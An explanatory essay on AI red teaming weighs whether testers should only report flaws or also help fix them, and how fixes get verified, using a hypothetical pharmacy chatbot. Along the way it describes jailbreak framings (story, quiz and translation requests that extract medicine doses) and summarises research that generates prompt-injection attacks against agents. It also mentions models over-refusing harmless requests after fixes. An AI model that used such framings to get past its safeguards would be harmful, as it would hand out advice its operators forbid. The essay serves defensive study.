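# Should AI red teams only report risks or also help fix them, and how are fixes verified?

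## What a red team does, and the steps from a finding to a verified fix

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. The attackers, who may be people or programs, form the red team, and the people who build and run the system's defences are the blue team. The red team produces findings, which are documented ways in which the system failed, with enough detail for somebody else to reproduce them. Practitioners disagree about what the red team should do next. In some organisations it hands its findings to the developers to fix, and in others it also works on the fix. In both cases, somebody then has to test whether the fix worked.

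*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the American military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified computer systems. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes how, by the early 2010s, companies such as Google and Facebook were also running bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws.

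In purple teaming, attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together, sharing attacks and trying out fixes. TechTarget's *Red vs. blue vs. purple team* describes a purple team as "a mix of both the red and blue teams". An exercise can also run without defenders, and the University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) lists the blue team as an optional element.

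Few AI researchers knew the term "red team" before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, testers have usually worked by conversing with a model, adapting their messages to its replies and trying to bring out behaviour that the developer has prohibited. To do this, they must get past safeguards, which are standing defences against misuse, such as the model's trained refusals or a classifier (a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) that blocks harmful content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain.

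Sources disagree about the purpose of red teaming. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after a workshop on AI testing that "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes the purpose more broadly, as both finding weaknesses and mitigating them.

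### Testing a model and testing a product

A model takes an input and returns an output. A product surrounds the model with standing instructions, filters, databases, user accounts and sometimes tools that let the model act. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), divides the red team's targets into models and products, and some of its findings have nothing to do with the model. In one AI video-processing service, the team found an outdated component through which a malicious file could reach the company's internal resources, a flaw that testing only the model would have missed. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

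Conversely, a weakness in the model may do little harm if the product has proper controls around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components in this way. Many companies rent their model from another firm, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns them that a well-tested model does not guarantee that the system they build on it is safe.

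### One finding, followed through seven steps

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain runs a customer chatbot on a model it rents from an AI developer. The pharmacy forbids the chatbot from recommending doses of prescription medicines and wants it to refer dosing questions to a pharmacist.

1. Discovery. A tester notices that the chatbot gives doses when a customer presents the request as part of a story. An employee, a contractor, a government tester, a bounty hunter or an ordinary customer could stumble on this, and so could an automated tool. Automated scans also report many successes that are not real, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute, so an expert has to check them by hand.

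2. Reproduction. The tester repeats the attack and gets a dose in 6 of 20 conversations. For that count to mean anything, the tester has to decide beforehand what qualifies as a success (any dose, or only a dangerous one?) and how many attempts to make, and has to keep logs. The discoverer can do this alone, but a member of the blue team who repeats it from the written record also checks the record.

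3. Severity rating. The tester can judge how easily the attack works. Judging how much harm a wrong dose would do takes a pharmacist, and the pharmacy's managers know how many customers ask such questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise called in subject experts in several operations. When outsiders report jailbreaks, the developer usually does the rating itself, often by unpublished criteria, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain. A shared scale has begun to appear for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which Anthropic published in collaboration with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

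4. Report. The discoverer normally writes it. In the Japanese procedure it contains the preconditions, the actual inputs and responses, the reason for counting the attack as a success, and a note on whether the system's operators noticed the attack while it was going on. If a flaw is serious and urgent, the testers tell the people concerned at once and write the report later.

5. Choice of fix. A fix, or mitigation, is any change meant to make a finding less likely or less harmful. The pharmacy's product manager would usually choose it, with advice from security and legal staff and perhaps from the tester. Some fixes are out of the pharmacy's hands, because only the developer can retrain the rented model.

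6. Follow-up test. After the change, somebody checks whether the problem is gone and whether the fix caused new ones. A replay test repeats the recorded attack unchanged; a variant test uses altered versions of it; an adaptive attack is a new one, designed against the fixed system by someone who knows the fix or can probe it. The testers may also keep back some material from the people making the fix, so that nobody can fit the fix to it, and this makes a held-out test. The original tester, the developers or a third party could run any of these.

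7. Closure. Somebody with authority over the product, or a risk committee, declares the matter finished. That can mean that the fix passed its test, or that the organisation has decided to live with the risk; Majumdar and colleagues note that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies. A regression test, which repeats an old finding after every later change, can reopen the case. The blue team can automate it.

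The later steps can easily end up with no one responsible for them. Feffer and colleagues' questions for anyone planning a red-team exercise include who is in charge of implementing the mitigation and how anyone will evaluate how well it works. In the Japanese procedure, the red team disbands once management has approved the improvement plan. The institute recommends attacking the system again afterwards "if necessary", which would mean bringing testers back.

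### The kinds of fix

The pharmacy could rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions. It could put a filter in front of the model to catch suspicious requests, or one behind it to catch any reply that contains a dose. It could remove drug information from the database the chatbot uses, or change the product so that every question about medicines goes to a human. It could close the accounts of customers who keep attacking the chatbot. The AI developer could retrain the model on examples of the attack paired with the right response. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests working in stages, from emergency measures to provisional ones to a fundamental remedy. It also suggests combining several defences, because none of them reliably stops every attack.

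When testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute examined the safeguards of two OpenAI systems, their findings led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its usage policies and how it trained its classifiers, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Most of these fixes depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

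### Why repairing a model differs from patching software

A security flaw in conventional software is often an isolated mistake that a small code change removes. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe such flaws as usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate. Harmful output from a language model tends to have none of these properties.

Repeating an attack a few times is not enough to verify a fix, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and the same input can produce a refusal now and a dose a minute later. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The pharmacy's attack succeeds 30% of the time, so even if nobody has changed anything, three attempts will all fail about 34% of the time, and ten will all fail about 3% of the time. If a fix lowers the success rate to 2%, ten attempts will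 all fail about 82% of the time. The tester could easily conclude that the problem is solved, though the attack would still succeed about 200 times in 10,000 attempts.

A model's behaviour comes from training, so an engineer can't fix a weakness by correcting a particular line of code. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that a tester who finds one successful prompt has little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would work. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend treating such a weakness as a class and each specific attack as one instance of it, so that nobody mistakes blocking one attack for removing the whole class. They add that software engineers have faced the same problem with Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. Spectre has no general patch, so the industry has settled for blocking known exploits and making new ones harder to develop.

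People disagree about how hard it is to repair models in practice. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

A fix can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Singh and colleagues describe how Google's developers tried to stop the Gemini image generator from depicting, say, every chief executive as a white man. They had the system add terms reflecting diversity to users' requests without telling them. In February 2024 it produced pictures of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers. A more common side effect is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Feffer and colleagues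 cite models that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. After retraining, the pharmacy's chatbot might decline to read out the label on a packet of aspirin.

### Who the red teamers are

Internal red teams work for the company that makes the product. They can get test environments and design documents, and they can get developers to listen to them. Of all red teamers, they have the most direct access to the people who can change the system. Their employer also has an interest in the outcome.

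Access varies most among hired outsiders. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and had only ordinary API access to the model, while invited experts had far more time and sometimes received versions without safeguards. Hired testers cannot force a developer to fix what they find. FAR.AI is a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. Its leader, Gleave, and Barton-Cooper report that these developers listen to findings but dispute how severe they are, set the timetable for fixes on their own and do not promise to act.

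Government testers can get even deeper access. For the OpenAI work, the UK institute's testers had model variants that do not refuse requests, and could read the reasoning of the program that monitors for misuse. Their collaborations with developers are voluntary, so they mostly rely on persuasion to change the product. Other parts of a government can do more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over an alleged jailbreak.

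Bounty hunters, and researchers who report flaws without being asked, generally work from the public version of a product and have no say in what the company does about their findings. Some have nowhere to send a report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

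### Four divisions of labour

How far the red team goes towards the fix is a matter of degree, and four positions mark out the scale.

- Report only. The red team documents what it found and the developers do the rest. Microsoft's AI red team has this remit on paper: it identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop mitigations.
- Report and recommend. The red team adds suggested remedies, which the developers may take or leave. In the Japanese guide the testers mention possible remedies in their report, and the product's manager draws up the improvement plan and answers for it.
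- Joint design. Testers and developers work out the fix together, as in purple teaming. Sinha and colleagues describe reporting in conventional security along these lines: the red team has to demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for its seriousness, and the host organisation has to collaborate with the red team on the mitigation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* likewise gives its experts both tasks, identifying vulnerabilities and strengthening safeguards.
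- Red-team ownership. The people who attacked the system also build the fix and are responsible for it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China and found several organisations that had merged the red and blue roles. One engineer at a technology company said that her team shares out simulated attacks each day, then identifies where and how to fix what it finds.

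People who favour report-only teams mainly value the testers' independence, while those who favour a larger role value the testers' knowledge of the attack. None of the four positions determines who runs the follow-up test. A report-only team can return to attack the repaired system, and a team that built the repair can leave the test to outsiders. If the team that built the repair also tests it, that is self-review, because the team is judging work it helped to produce.

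## The case for red teams that only report

Four arguments support report-only red teams: that testers judge their own fixes too leniently, that a test loses its value once developers train against it, that good attackers are too scarce to assign to fixing, and that a company selling both tests and defences profits from alarming results. Some of these arguments apply to testers who build fixes but barely to those who only suggest them.

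### Self-review

Suppose the tester who found the pharmacy chatbot's flaw also designs the fix, a filter that blocks any reply containing a number followed by "milligrams", and then runs the follow-up test. She would like the filter to pass, because it was her idea and her managers will judge her by it. She can favor it without lying, since she chooses how many attempts to make, which variants to try and whether a borderline reply counts as a failure. And however honest she is, if it didn't occur to her while designing the filter that the chatbot could give a dose as "two tablets", it probably won't occur to her while testing.

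The argument assumes that designing a fix gives a tester a stake in it or blinds her to its gaps, that the test leaves room for judgment, and that the designer or a close colleague runs the test. The second assumption is easy to defend for AI. Participants in CSET's workshop acknowledged that red teaming has no best practices yet. CSET also calls the work highly subjective, because who joins the team and what they look for depend on the organisers' guesses about a model's effects.

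The argument's weak premise is that the designer of a fix also tests it. If somebody else runs the follow-up test (a later section discusses who), the red team can help with the fix without reviewing its own work. Defenders of report-only teams can answer that this requires a second group of capable attackers, which a small organisation may not have. If everyone who understands the attack has worked on the fix, nobody is left to test it independently.

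A tester who recommends a fix has less of a stake in it than one who builds it. If she writes "consider filtering the replies", she has put little effort into the idea, and the developers may well do something else. If they adopt her suggestion, her blind spot remains, but they will have worked out the details themselves and may notice what she missed.

### The rule in financial auditing

Accountants have long had rules on self-review. In a financial audit, an outside firm examines a company's accounts and tells investors whether they give a fair picture. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that professional bodies in many countries adopt. One of these bodies, ACCA, incorporates the 2025 edition of the board's handbook in *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

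The international code defines a self-review threat as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate earlier judgments or work, their own or a colleague's, when they rely on them for a current task. A firm that valued a client's office buildings would face this threat when it audited the accounts that include the valuation. The definition covers the whole firm, so assigning the audit to someone else there does not remove the threat.

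A threat does not automatically disqualify the accountant. Under the code that the IFA, a British accountancy body, brought into effect in March 2020, accountants judge whether a threat is at an acceptable level by asking what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude. If it is too high, they must address it, for example by taking steps to reduce it (accountants call these "safeguards", which has a different meaning in AI). The international code is now stricter about audits of listed companies, banks and other organisations in which the public has a large interest. An audit firm may not sell such a client any service that might create a self-review threat for the audit. It may still give advice and recommendations on matters that come up during the audit if the client's managers make the decisions.

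American law has a similar rule. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. Section 201 of the act forbids the auditor of a public company to keep that client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or perform management functions, among other services. The client's audit committee must approve services outside the list, such as tax work, in advance.

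An auditor who discovers that employees can approve their own expenses may report the weakness and recommend that a second person sign each claim, but must not design the new payment system. An AI red team that followed the same rule would report risks and recommend fixes. People who cite auditing in favour of strict report-only teams are therefore asking for more separation than auditors practise.

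The analogy is also limited because an auditor's opinion serves investors, who cannot inspect the books themselves. Most red-team reports go to the developer, who commissioned the work and has reasons to want an accurate answer. An internal red team reporting to the developer is more like a company's own quality inspectors than its outside auditor. The analogy becomes much closer when a developer tells customers or a regulator that an independent team has confirmed a fix, because they then rely on a judgment they cannot check. Accountants have rules for comparable cases. IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025) lists a section, separate from the audit rules, on selling other services to clients when the firm also provides them with assurance about something other than their financial statements.

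Red teaming differs from auditing in two further ways. The first weakens the case for teams that only report. A false figure in a set of accounts can stay hidden for years, whereas thousands of people start using a repaired chatbot the day it goes live, and some of them will attack it. Their complaints can expose a bad fix that its designer approved too easily, though this is less likely with the most dangerous misuse, because someone who finds a working jailbreak for a serious crime has good reason to keep quiet. The second difference strengthens the case. Auditors hold licences and work to detailed standards, and regulators inspect their files. Red teamers have no comparable system, so a biased tester has more freedom to reach the preferred result.

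The analogy therefore supports a narrow rule that whoever vouches for a fix to outsiders should not have built it. It gives much weaker grounds for keeping the red team away from fixes when its verdict is read only by the company that bears the consequences. Limiting a red team to reporting also doesn't guarantee its independence. The same list from IESBA has a section on staff who have worked with one client for a long time, and a red team that has tested the same developer for years could grow too friendly with it even if it never helps fix anything.

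### Red teaming as measurement

CSET holds that red teaming measures security without improving it. This position began as a warning about careless language. CSET observes that people who hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" often take it as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. A red team can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, and its results describe the system under particular conditions at one moment.

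The definition of red teaming doesn't by itself justify report-only teams, since it would be odd to forbid people who measure something from helping to improve it. The case for such teams also depends on Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If the developers know the test, they can improve the score without improving the model much.

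Suppose the pharmacy's testers write 200 different requests that ask for a dose as part of a story, and the chatbot gives one in reply to 60 of them, or 30%. The testers hand all 200 to the AI developer, who retrains the model on them. The model now refuses every one, so the measured success rate is zero. On story requests that the developer never saw, the rate might have fallen only to 20%, and the pharmacy cannot learn this from its 200 requests. If the testers had handed over 100 and kept the other 100, they would have seen the chatbot give a dose in reply to about 20 of the requests they kept.

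A red teamer who helps with repairs makes this problem worse, because she brings everything she knows about the attack, including examples she would otherwise have saved for the test. But a report-only team can cause it too, because a developer who can reproduce a failure from a written report can also train on it. Protecting the test therefore means keeping some prompts from the developers, whether the red team helps with repairs or only writes reports.

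### Google's held-out tests

Google has built this kind of withholding into its testing. Its guidance for outside developers separates development evaluations from assurance evaluations. Developers run development evaluations throughout training to check the model against its launch criteria and see whether mitigations have had any effect. A group outside the model team runs assurance evaluations, usually at the end of an important milestone or training run, to inform governance decisions. That group keeps strict control of the test data and passes back only high-level insights to help with mitigation.

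Google followed this pattern for its Gemini 2.5 models in 2025. The assurance testers told the model developers their high-level findings but withheld the individual prompt sets so that nobody could fit the model to them. They also reported to an internal council that reviewed the release. Product teams received the findings and used them to add further protections, such as filters, so the testing contributed to fixes that the testers didn't build themselves.

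The company describes its human red teaming in similar terms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which summarises the model's design and testing, says that specialists outside the model development team do the red teaming and that high-level findings go back to that team. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, uses almost the same wording and adds that the specialists belong to Google's Trust & Safety organisation. Neither card mentions withholding prompts, which Google has described doing in its assurance evaluations. The wording may have changed since July, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

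In August 2026 Google announced a way to keep outsiders' test questions from its own staff. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who has peeked at the exam. Outside testers previously had to either show Google their prompts or ask for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which companies guard as trade secrets. Contracts and promises not to keep logs gave the testers some protection. In the pilot, the test runs inside a sealed computing environment, and both sides can verify cryptographically that Google cannot see the prompts and the testers cannot see the weights. The partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the industry consortium MLCommons, used it to run confidential benchmarks on a Gemini Flash Lite model. A benchmark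 is a prepared set of questions, which is easier to keep confidential than the work of a human attacker who adapts to each reply.

Withholding prompts can make problems harder to fix. If the pharmacy's testers tell the developer only that the chatbot "sometimes gives doses in fictional settings", the developer has to rediscover the attack before repairing it, and may repair a slightly different one. Changing the test prompts also makes it harder to compare models over time. Google keeps updating its adversarial datasets as risks change, and acknowledged with Gemini 2.5 that this made strict comparisons between model families difficult. Its model cards are good evidence that a large developer considers the separation between testers and developers worth having, but they don't compare scores on disclosed and withheld prompts, so they don't show how much more accurate the tests become.

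Not everyone shares CSET's description of red teaming, either. According to Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the company carried out its evaluations and red teaming "to help improve the model and inform decision-making". Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, list analysing the evidence to mitigate misbehaviour as one of the four steps in most exercises. They also quote the definition in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, which described red teaming as often taking place "in collaboration with developers of AI". CSET itself suggests comparing how much a tester has to alter a prompt to get past the defences of different versions of a model, partly because the results might help researchers improve those defences.

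The best reply to the measurement argument accepts its main premise but divides the work between two groups. Some red teamers can share everything with the developers and help them, while others keep their prompts secret and do the measuring. Google appears to do something like this. Besides its outside testers, it has an internal Gemini team that constantly attacks the model with automated tools to find security weaknesses (Google DeepMind, 2025). A small organisation with one red team could set aside some of its test material before repairs begin, but testers who join the repairs would have to avoid describing the reserved attacks to their colleagues, which is difficult when they are trying to be helpful.

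### Attacking skill as a scarce resource

Few people have the technical knowledge, persistence and imagination to find new ways to break a model, while many engineers can install a filter or prepare training data. If both of these things are true, an organisation gets more from its attackers by keeping them on attacks and leaving repairs to people who cannot do the attackers' job. CSET gives some support to the premise that attackers' time is short. It attributes the habit of testing a single model in isolation partly to testers' limited time and capacity, though many of the harms people worry about come from the larger system around the model. Testers who also make repairs have less time to test the rest of that system.

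Suppose a tester needs two and a half days to find a serious flaw, so she finds two in a five-day week. If helping to fix each flaw takes her another two and a half days, she finds only one a week. If the developers could have fixed it without her, the organisation loses one discovery a week with no benefit in return.

The calculation changes if the developers can't keep up. Suppose they fix one flaw a week on their own while she finds two. After ten weeks there are ten known, unrepaired flaws, and finding an eleventh doesn't make the product safer. Now suppose she spends one day a week helping with repairs. She finds only 1.6 flaws a week, but if her advice raises the developers' pace to 1.6 as well, they fix everything she finds. The scarcity argument therefore depends on discovery being the bottleneck. Whether developers act on the reports they receive is a question for later evidence.

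Automation also affects how much an organisation loses when a human attacker spends a day on a fix. The more of the searching that programs do, the smaller that loss is. Google DeepMind built an automated system to attack Gemini partly because it considers finding these weaknesses by hand slow and inefficient. But its model card for Gemini 3 Pro presents automated red teaming as a complement to human attackers' work. The attacks that programs miss may be the ones that most need a skilled person, which would make that person's time more valuable.

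There is little evidence on how scarce capable attackers are. CSET's remark is about the limits on any testing exercise, not the number of capable attackers or how they spend their time. Scarcity is also a weak argument against having red teams recommend fixes, since a tester who has just spent days on an attack can write a paragraph about possible remedies in an hour. The argument is strongest against making the red team own the fix, because the owner has to maintain it, answer complaints about over-refusal and return to it whenever the model changes.

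### Vendors that sell both tests and defences

Some companies that sell red teaming also sell defences, and the security company Palo Alto Networks connects the two. Its *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* explains that a customer first runs a red-teaming assessment on its model, application or agent (a program in which a model takes actions by itself). The resulting report matches each category of risk found to a recommended setting for guardrails that work while the system is running. These might include protection against prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads) for a security weakness, or moderation of toxic content for a safety problem. The report also suggests other measures, ranked by how effective and feasible they are. The customer creates the recommended security profiles and attaches them to its systems by hand.

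A vendor in this position earns money from the test and may earn more from the defence it recommends. It also designs the test, and it often knows better than the buyer which results are serious. Critics can conclude from this that the findings will lean towards problems that the vendor's product can address. Without inventing anything, the vendor could count twenty versions of one attack as twenty findings, give each a generous severity rating, or test mainly for problems that its guardrails catch. A customer would have trouble noticing this last bias, because problems the vendor didn't test for would not appear in the report. The pharmacy's best fix might be to send every question about medicines to a pharmacist, but a company that sells filters has no financial reason to suggest it.

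After Enron, lawmakers worried that an auditor hoping to keep its consulting fees would be too lenient with the client. A red-teaming vendor hoping to sell a defence has a reason to exaggerate the problem instead. Once the customer has bought the defence, the vendor has a reason to exaggerate how well it works, because a follow-up test that defeats it would embarrass the vendor.

Palo Alto Networks' documentation shows that such products exist, not that the company inflates its findings. The arrangement also has advantages for customers. The company says this spares them from setting up their defences by trial and error. A vendor that knows its own guardrails well can recommend exact settings where an outsider might offer only general advice. Customers can also replay a reported attack to see whether it works, which exposes false findings but not risks the vendor left out.

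Banning vendors from recommending fixes would not remove their financial interests. A company that sells only tests has reason to find enough problems to justify its fee, and perhaps to avoid finding so many that the client hires a more lenient tester next year. Customers can limit the conflict of interest by asking for recommendations that describe a function ("block replies that contain a dose") without naming a product, and by hiring a different company for the follow-up test. In-house and government red teams normally have no defences to sell, so this conflict is no reason to keep them from helping with a fix.

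## The case for red teams that also help with the fix

The main reason to involve testers in a fix is that they know more about a weakness than they write down. A tester has usually tried many other approaches before writing up a finding, and she remembers which ones also worked, which failed, and what she planned to try next.

Suppose the pharmacy's tester tries five approaches on the chatbot, in 20 conversations each. When she asks for a dose outright, or pleads for one, the chatbot always refuses. It gives a dose in 6 conversations when she puts the request in a story, in 5 when she calls it a quiz question, and in 4 when she calls it a translation exercise. Her report form has room for one attack, so she reports the story approach, which worked most often.

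A developer who has only the report will probably conclude that the chatbot's weakness is fictional requests. He adds a filter that catches requests for stories about medicines, replays the recorded conversations and gets a refusal every time. Suppose 1,000 customers try to get a dose from the chatbot, 400 by asking for a story, 300 for a quiz and 300 for a translation. About 255 would have succeeded before the fix, and about 135 still do after it. Anyone whose story request fails can also switch to a quiz.

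The tester could have told him that the fictional framing mattered little. The chatbot refused only when she seemed to want the medicine for herself, so she suspects its training covered patients' questions and little else. Checking every reply for a dose, whatever the request looked like, would catch all three approaches.

She could put much of this in a longer report, including the failed attempts and her guess at the cause. But she can't answer the developer's questions about a particular fix before he has one in mind. If he proposes the filter, she can tell him at once that a quiz would get round it. If he proposes retraining the model, she can suggest what kinds of examples to include. He also knows things she doesn't. For example, thousands of customers may ask the chatbot to read out the label on a packet, and her check on replies would block the answer.

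The more people a finding passes through, the more of this knowledge can be lost. *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, Microsoft, July 2024) describes how the company's AI red team sends each issue to a separate measurement team, which evaluates how serious it is. Other experts then deal with it. The person who designs the fix may never have spoken to the person who found the problem. But a measurement team that tries many versions of an attack may discover related ones that the original tester missed.

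### Many successful attacks, few strategies

An experiment with automated attackers suggests that a long list of successful attacks can be a poor basis for a fix. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn by trial and error to write successful prompt injection attacks against AI agents. They then trained models to resist the attacks each program had found. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the 560 training tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33%.

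Training on PISmith's attacks protected models less well than training on RL-Hammer's in three of four comparisons, though one might expect the opposite. He and colleagues retrained two models on each set of attacks, using two training methods. They then attacked the retrained models in three ways that the models had not met in training, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack. In the comparison with the largest gap, that rate was 47.5% against the model trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the model trained on RL-Hammer's. However, there were only 40 test tasks, and the gap in each of the other three comparisons was one or two tasks.

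He and colleagues suspect that the programs kept rewording a few strategies. A model trained on thousands of rewordings may then learn to resist only one kind of attack. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and measured how well the accumulated descriptions accounted for attacks from another source. The measure soon stopped rising for both programs, even as they found more successful attacks. The researchers then built a program that earns an extra reward for finding a new strategy, and used a new training method of their own to train models on its attacks. Attacks that adapted to the retrained models succeeded on 0% to 10% of tasks, depending on the model. The training method may account for part of that improvement.

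The attackers in this experiment were programs, so it doesn't show how much a human tester helps by explaining an attack to a developer. But it does show why an explanation might matter, since the pharmacy's developer had six transcripts that looked like separate pieces of evidence but all came from one strategy. A red team that has to help with the fix also has a reason to look for different weaknesses, whereas a team that managers judge by its number of findings can do well by reporting the same weakness repeatedly.

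Testers often don't know why an attack worked, which limits the knowledge argument. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this about their own operations at Microsoft. The pharmacy's tester may be wrong about the chatbot's training, and a developer who builds a fix around her guess could waste weeks. But she can still give developers something to act on without knowing the cause. For example, when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both pictures and text, they found its safeguards much easier to get past through pictures.

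### Red teaming as a way to improve a system

Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as a collaborative exercise whose ultimate purpose is to improve a product, whereas CSET thinks it only measures security. They criticise people who treat it as a contest to collect clever "gotcha" flags. They write that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track the problems that testers find, rank them by risk, fix them and verify that the fixes don't introduce new ones.

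The US government defines red teams similarly for its national security systems. *Red team*, an entry in the computer security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the team's objective as improving an organisation's security, partly by showing the effects of successful attacks and partly by "demonstrating what works for the defenders". A tester who only documents failures would be doing half of that job. She could do the other half by reporting which defences stopped her, without designing new ones.

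Majumdar and colleagues make their demands of the whole organisation. If the pharmacy's developers track, fix and recheck every finding themselves, a red team that only reports is not just for show. On this argument, testers have a good reason to ask what happened to their findings, but a weaker reason to work on the fixes.

The case for red teams helping with the fix is stronger when red teaming starts early. Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and want red teams to question decisions at each stage. They also want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team throughout. For instance, before the pharmacy builds its chatbot, the red team could ask whether the chatbot needs access to dosing information. Since there is no system to attack or repair yet, warning the pharmacy about the risk also means advising it on the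 design.

In practice, testers often arrive too late for this. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it happening just before release. Changes are expensive by then, and a finding that casts doubt on the basic design meets resistance because it could delay the product.

### What each side owes the other

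Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, hold up conventional computer security, where testers and hosts share the work on a fix, as a model. They think AI red teaming lacks this culture of mutual accountability. To encourage it, Sinha and colleagues set out four pairs of duties:

| The host organisation | The red team |
|---|---|
| Sets the scope, the goals, the attackers to imitate and what the testers should deliver to inform fixes, such as reports or demonstrations | Advises on these rules from experience, puts the host's goals first and keeps to the rules |
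| Gives reasonable legal protection to people who test in good faith | Tests in good faith and stays within the agreed bounds |
| Sets a disclosure policy and lets testers publish flaws after a grace period | Reports flaws in line with that policy |
| Settles who will coordinate disclosure with other affected organisations, and keeps the red team informed | Does the coordinating if that is its job; otherwise considers asking about progress |

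None of the four pairs covers making the fix. Sinha and colleagues assign that duty only in the accompanying text, where the host must develop and implement the fix with the red team's help. The host therefore keeps final responsibility. The pharmacy has to involve its tester, but its own managers decide what to change and are responsible for the result.

The omission could matter to anyone who uses the list as a template. If the pharmacy based its contract on only the four pairs, it could fulfil them all and still leave the flaw in place. The tester would have the right to publish after the grace period, which puts some pressure on the pharmacy, but no right to take part in the repair. A fifth pair could require the host to consult the red team and then decide on a fix by a certain date, and require the red team to answer the developers' questions.

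Sinha and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. Helping only OpenAI with its fix would not have been enough, because the researchers' knowledge was useful to every developer whose models might share the flaw.

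### Weaknesses with no complete fix

For many weaknesses in AI, nobody knows a complete fix. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a program misclassifies them, such as a slightly changed photograph. By 2025, researchers had studied them in image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress. Conventional security has a few such problems too. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design, but so many networks depend on it that replacing it is impractical.

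The industry makes do with partial measures and uses several defences against attackers, as it does with the Spectre flaws in processors. For AI, Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to promote designs that stay secure even if the model fails, and to emphasise layers of defence around it. They think now is a good time for this, because AI systems don't yet depend on insecure older technology the way the internet does.

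Red teamers can use their experience of attacking a system to advise on how to layer its defenses. Suppose the pharmacy relies on a filter for requests, the model's own refusals and a filter for replies, and each stops 90% of attacks. If the three fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. If the same attacks defeat all three, one in ten does. Testing each layer separately wouldn't distinguish these cases, because each would stop 90% of attacks in both. A tester who has got past all three may know that both filters work only in English and that the model's training against giving doses was also mainly in English. She can then recommend a layer that doesn't depend on language, such as removing dosing information from the chatbot's database.

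Bullwinkel and colleagues give a similar reason for looking beyond the model. They advise engineers to assume that a language model can produce any output when given input from somebody they don't trust, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. They think the realistic goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. A tester can help with that because she knows how long her attack took and which defence delayed her most. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest that purple teaming may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of red teaming, partly because fixes can introduce new risks.

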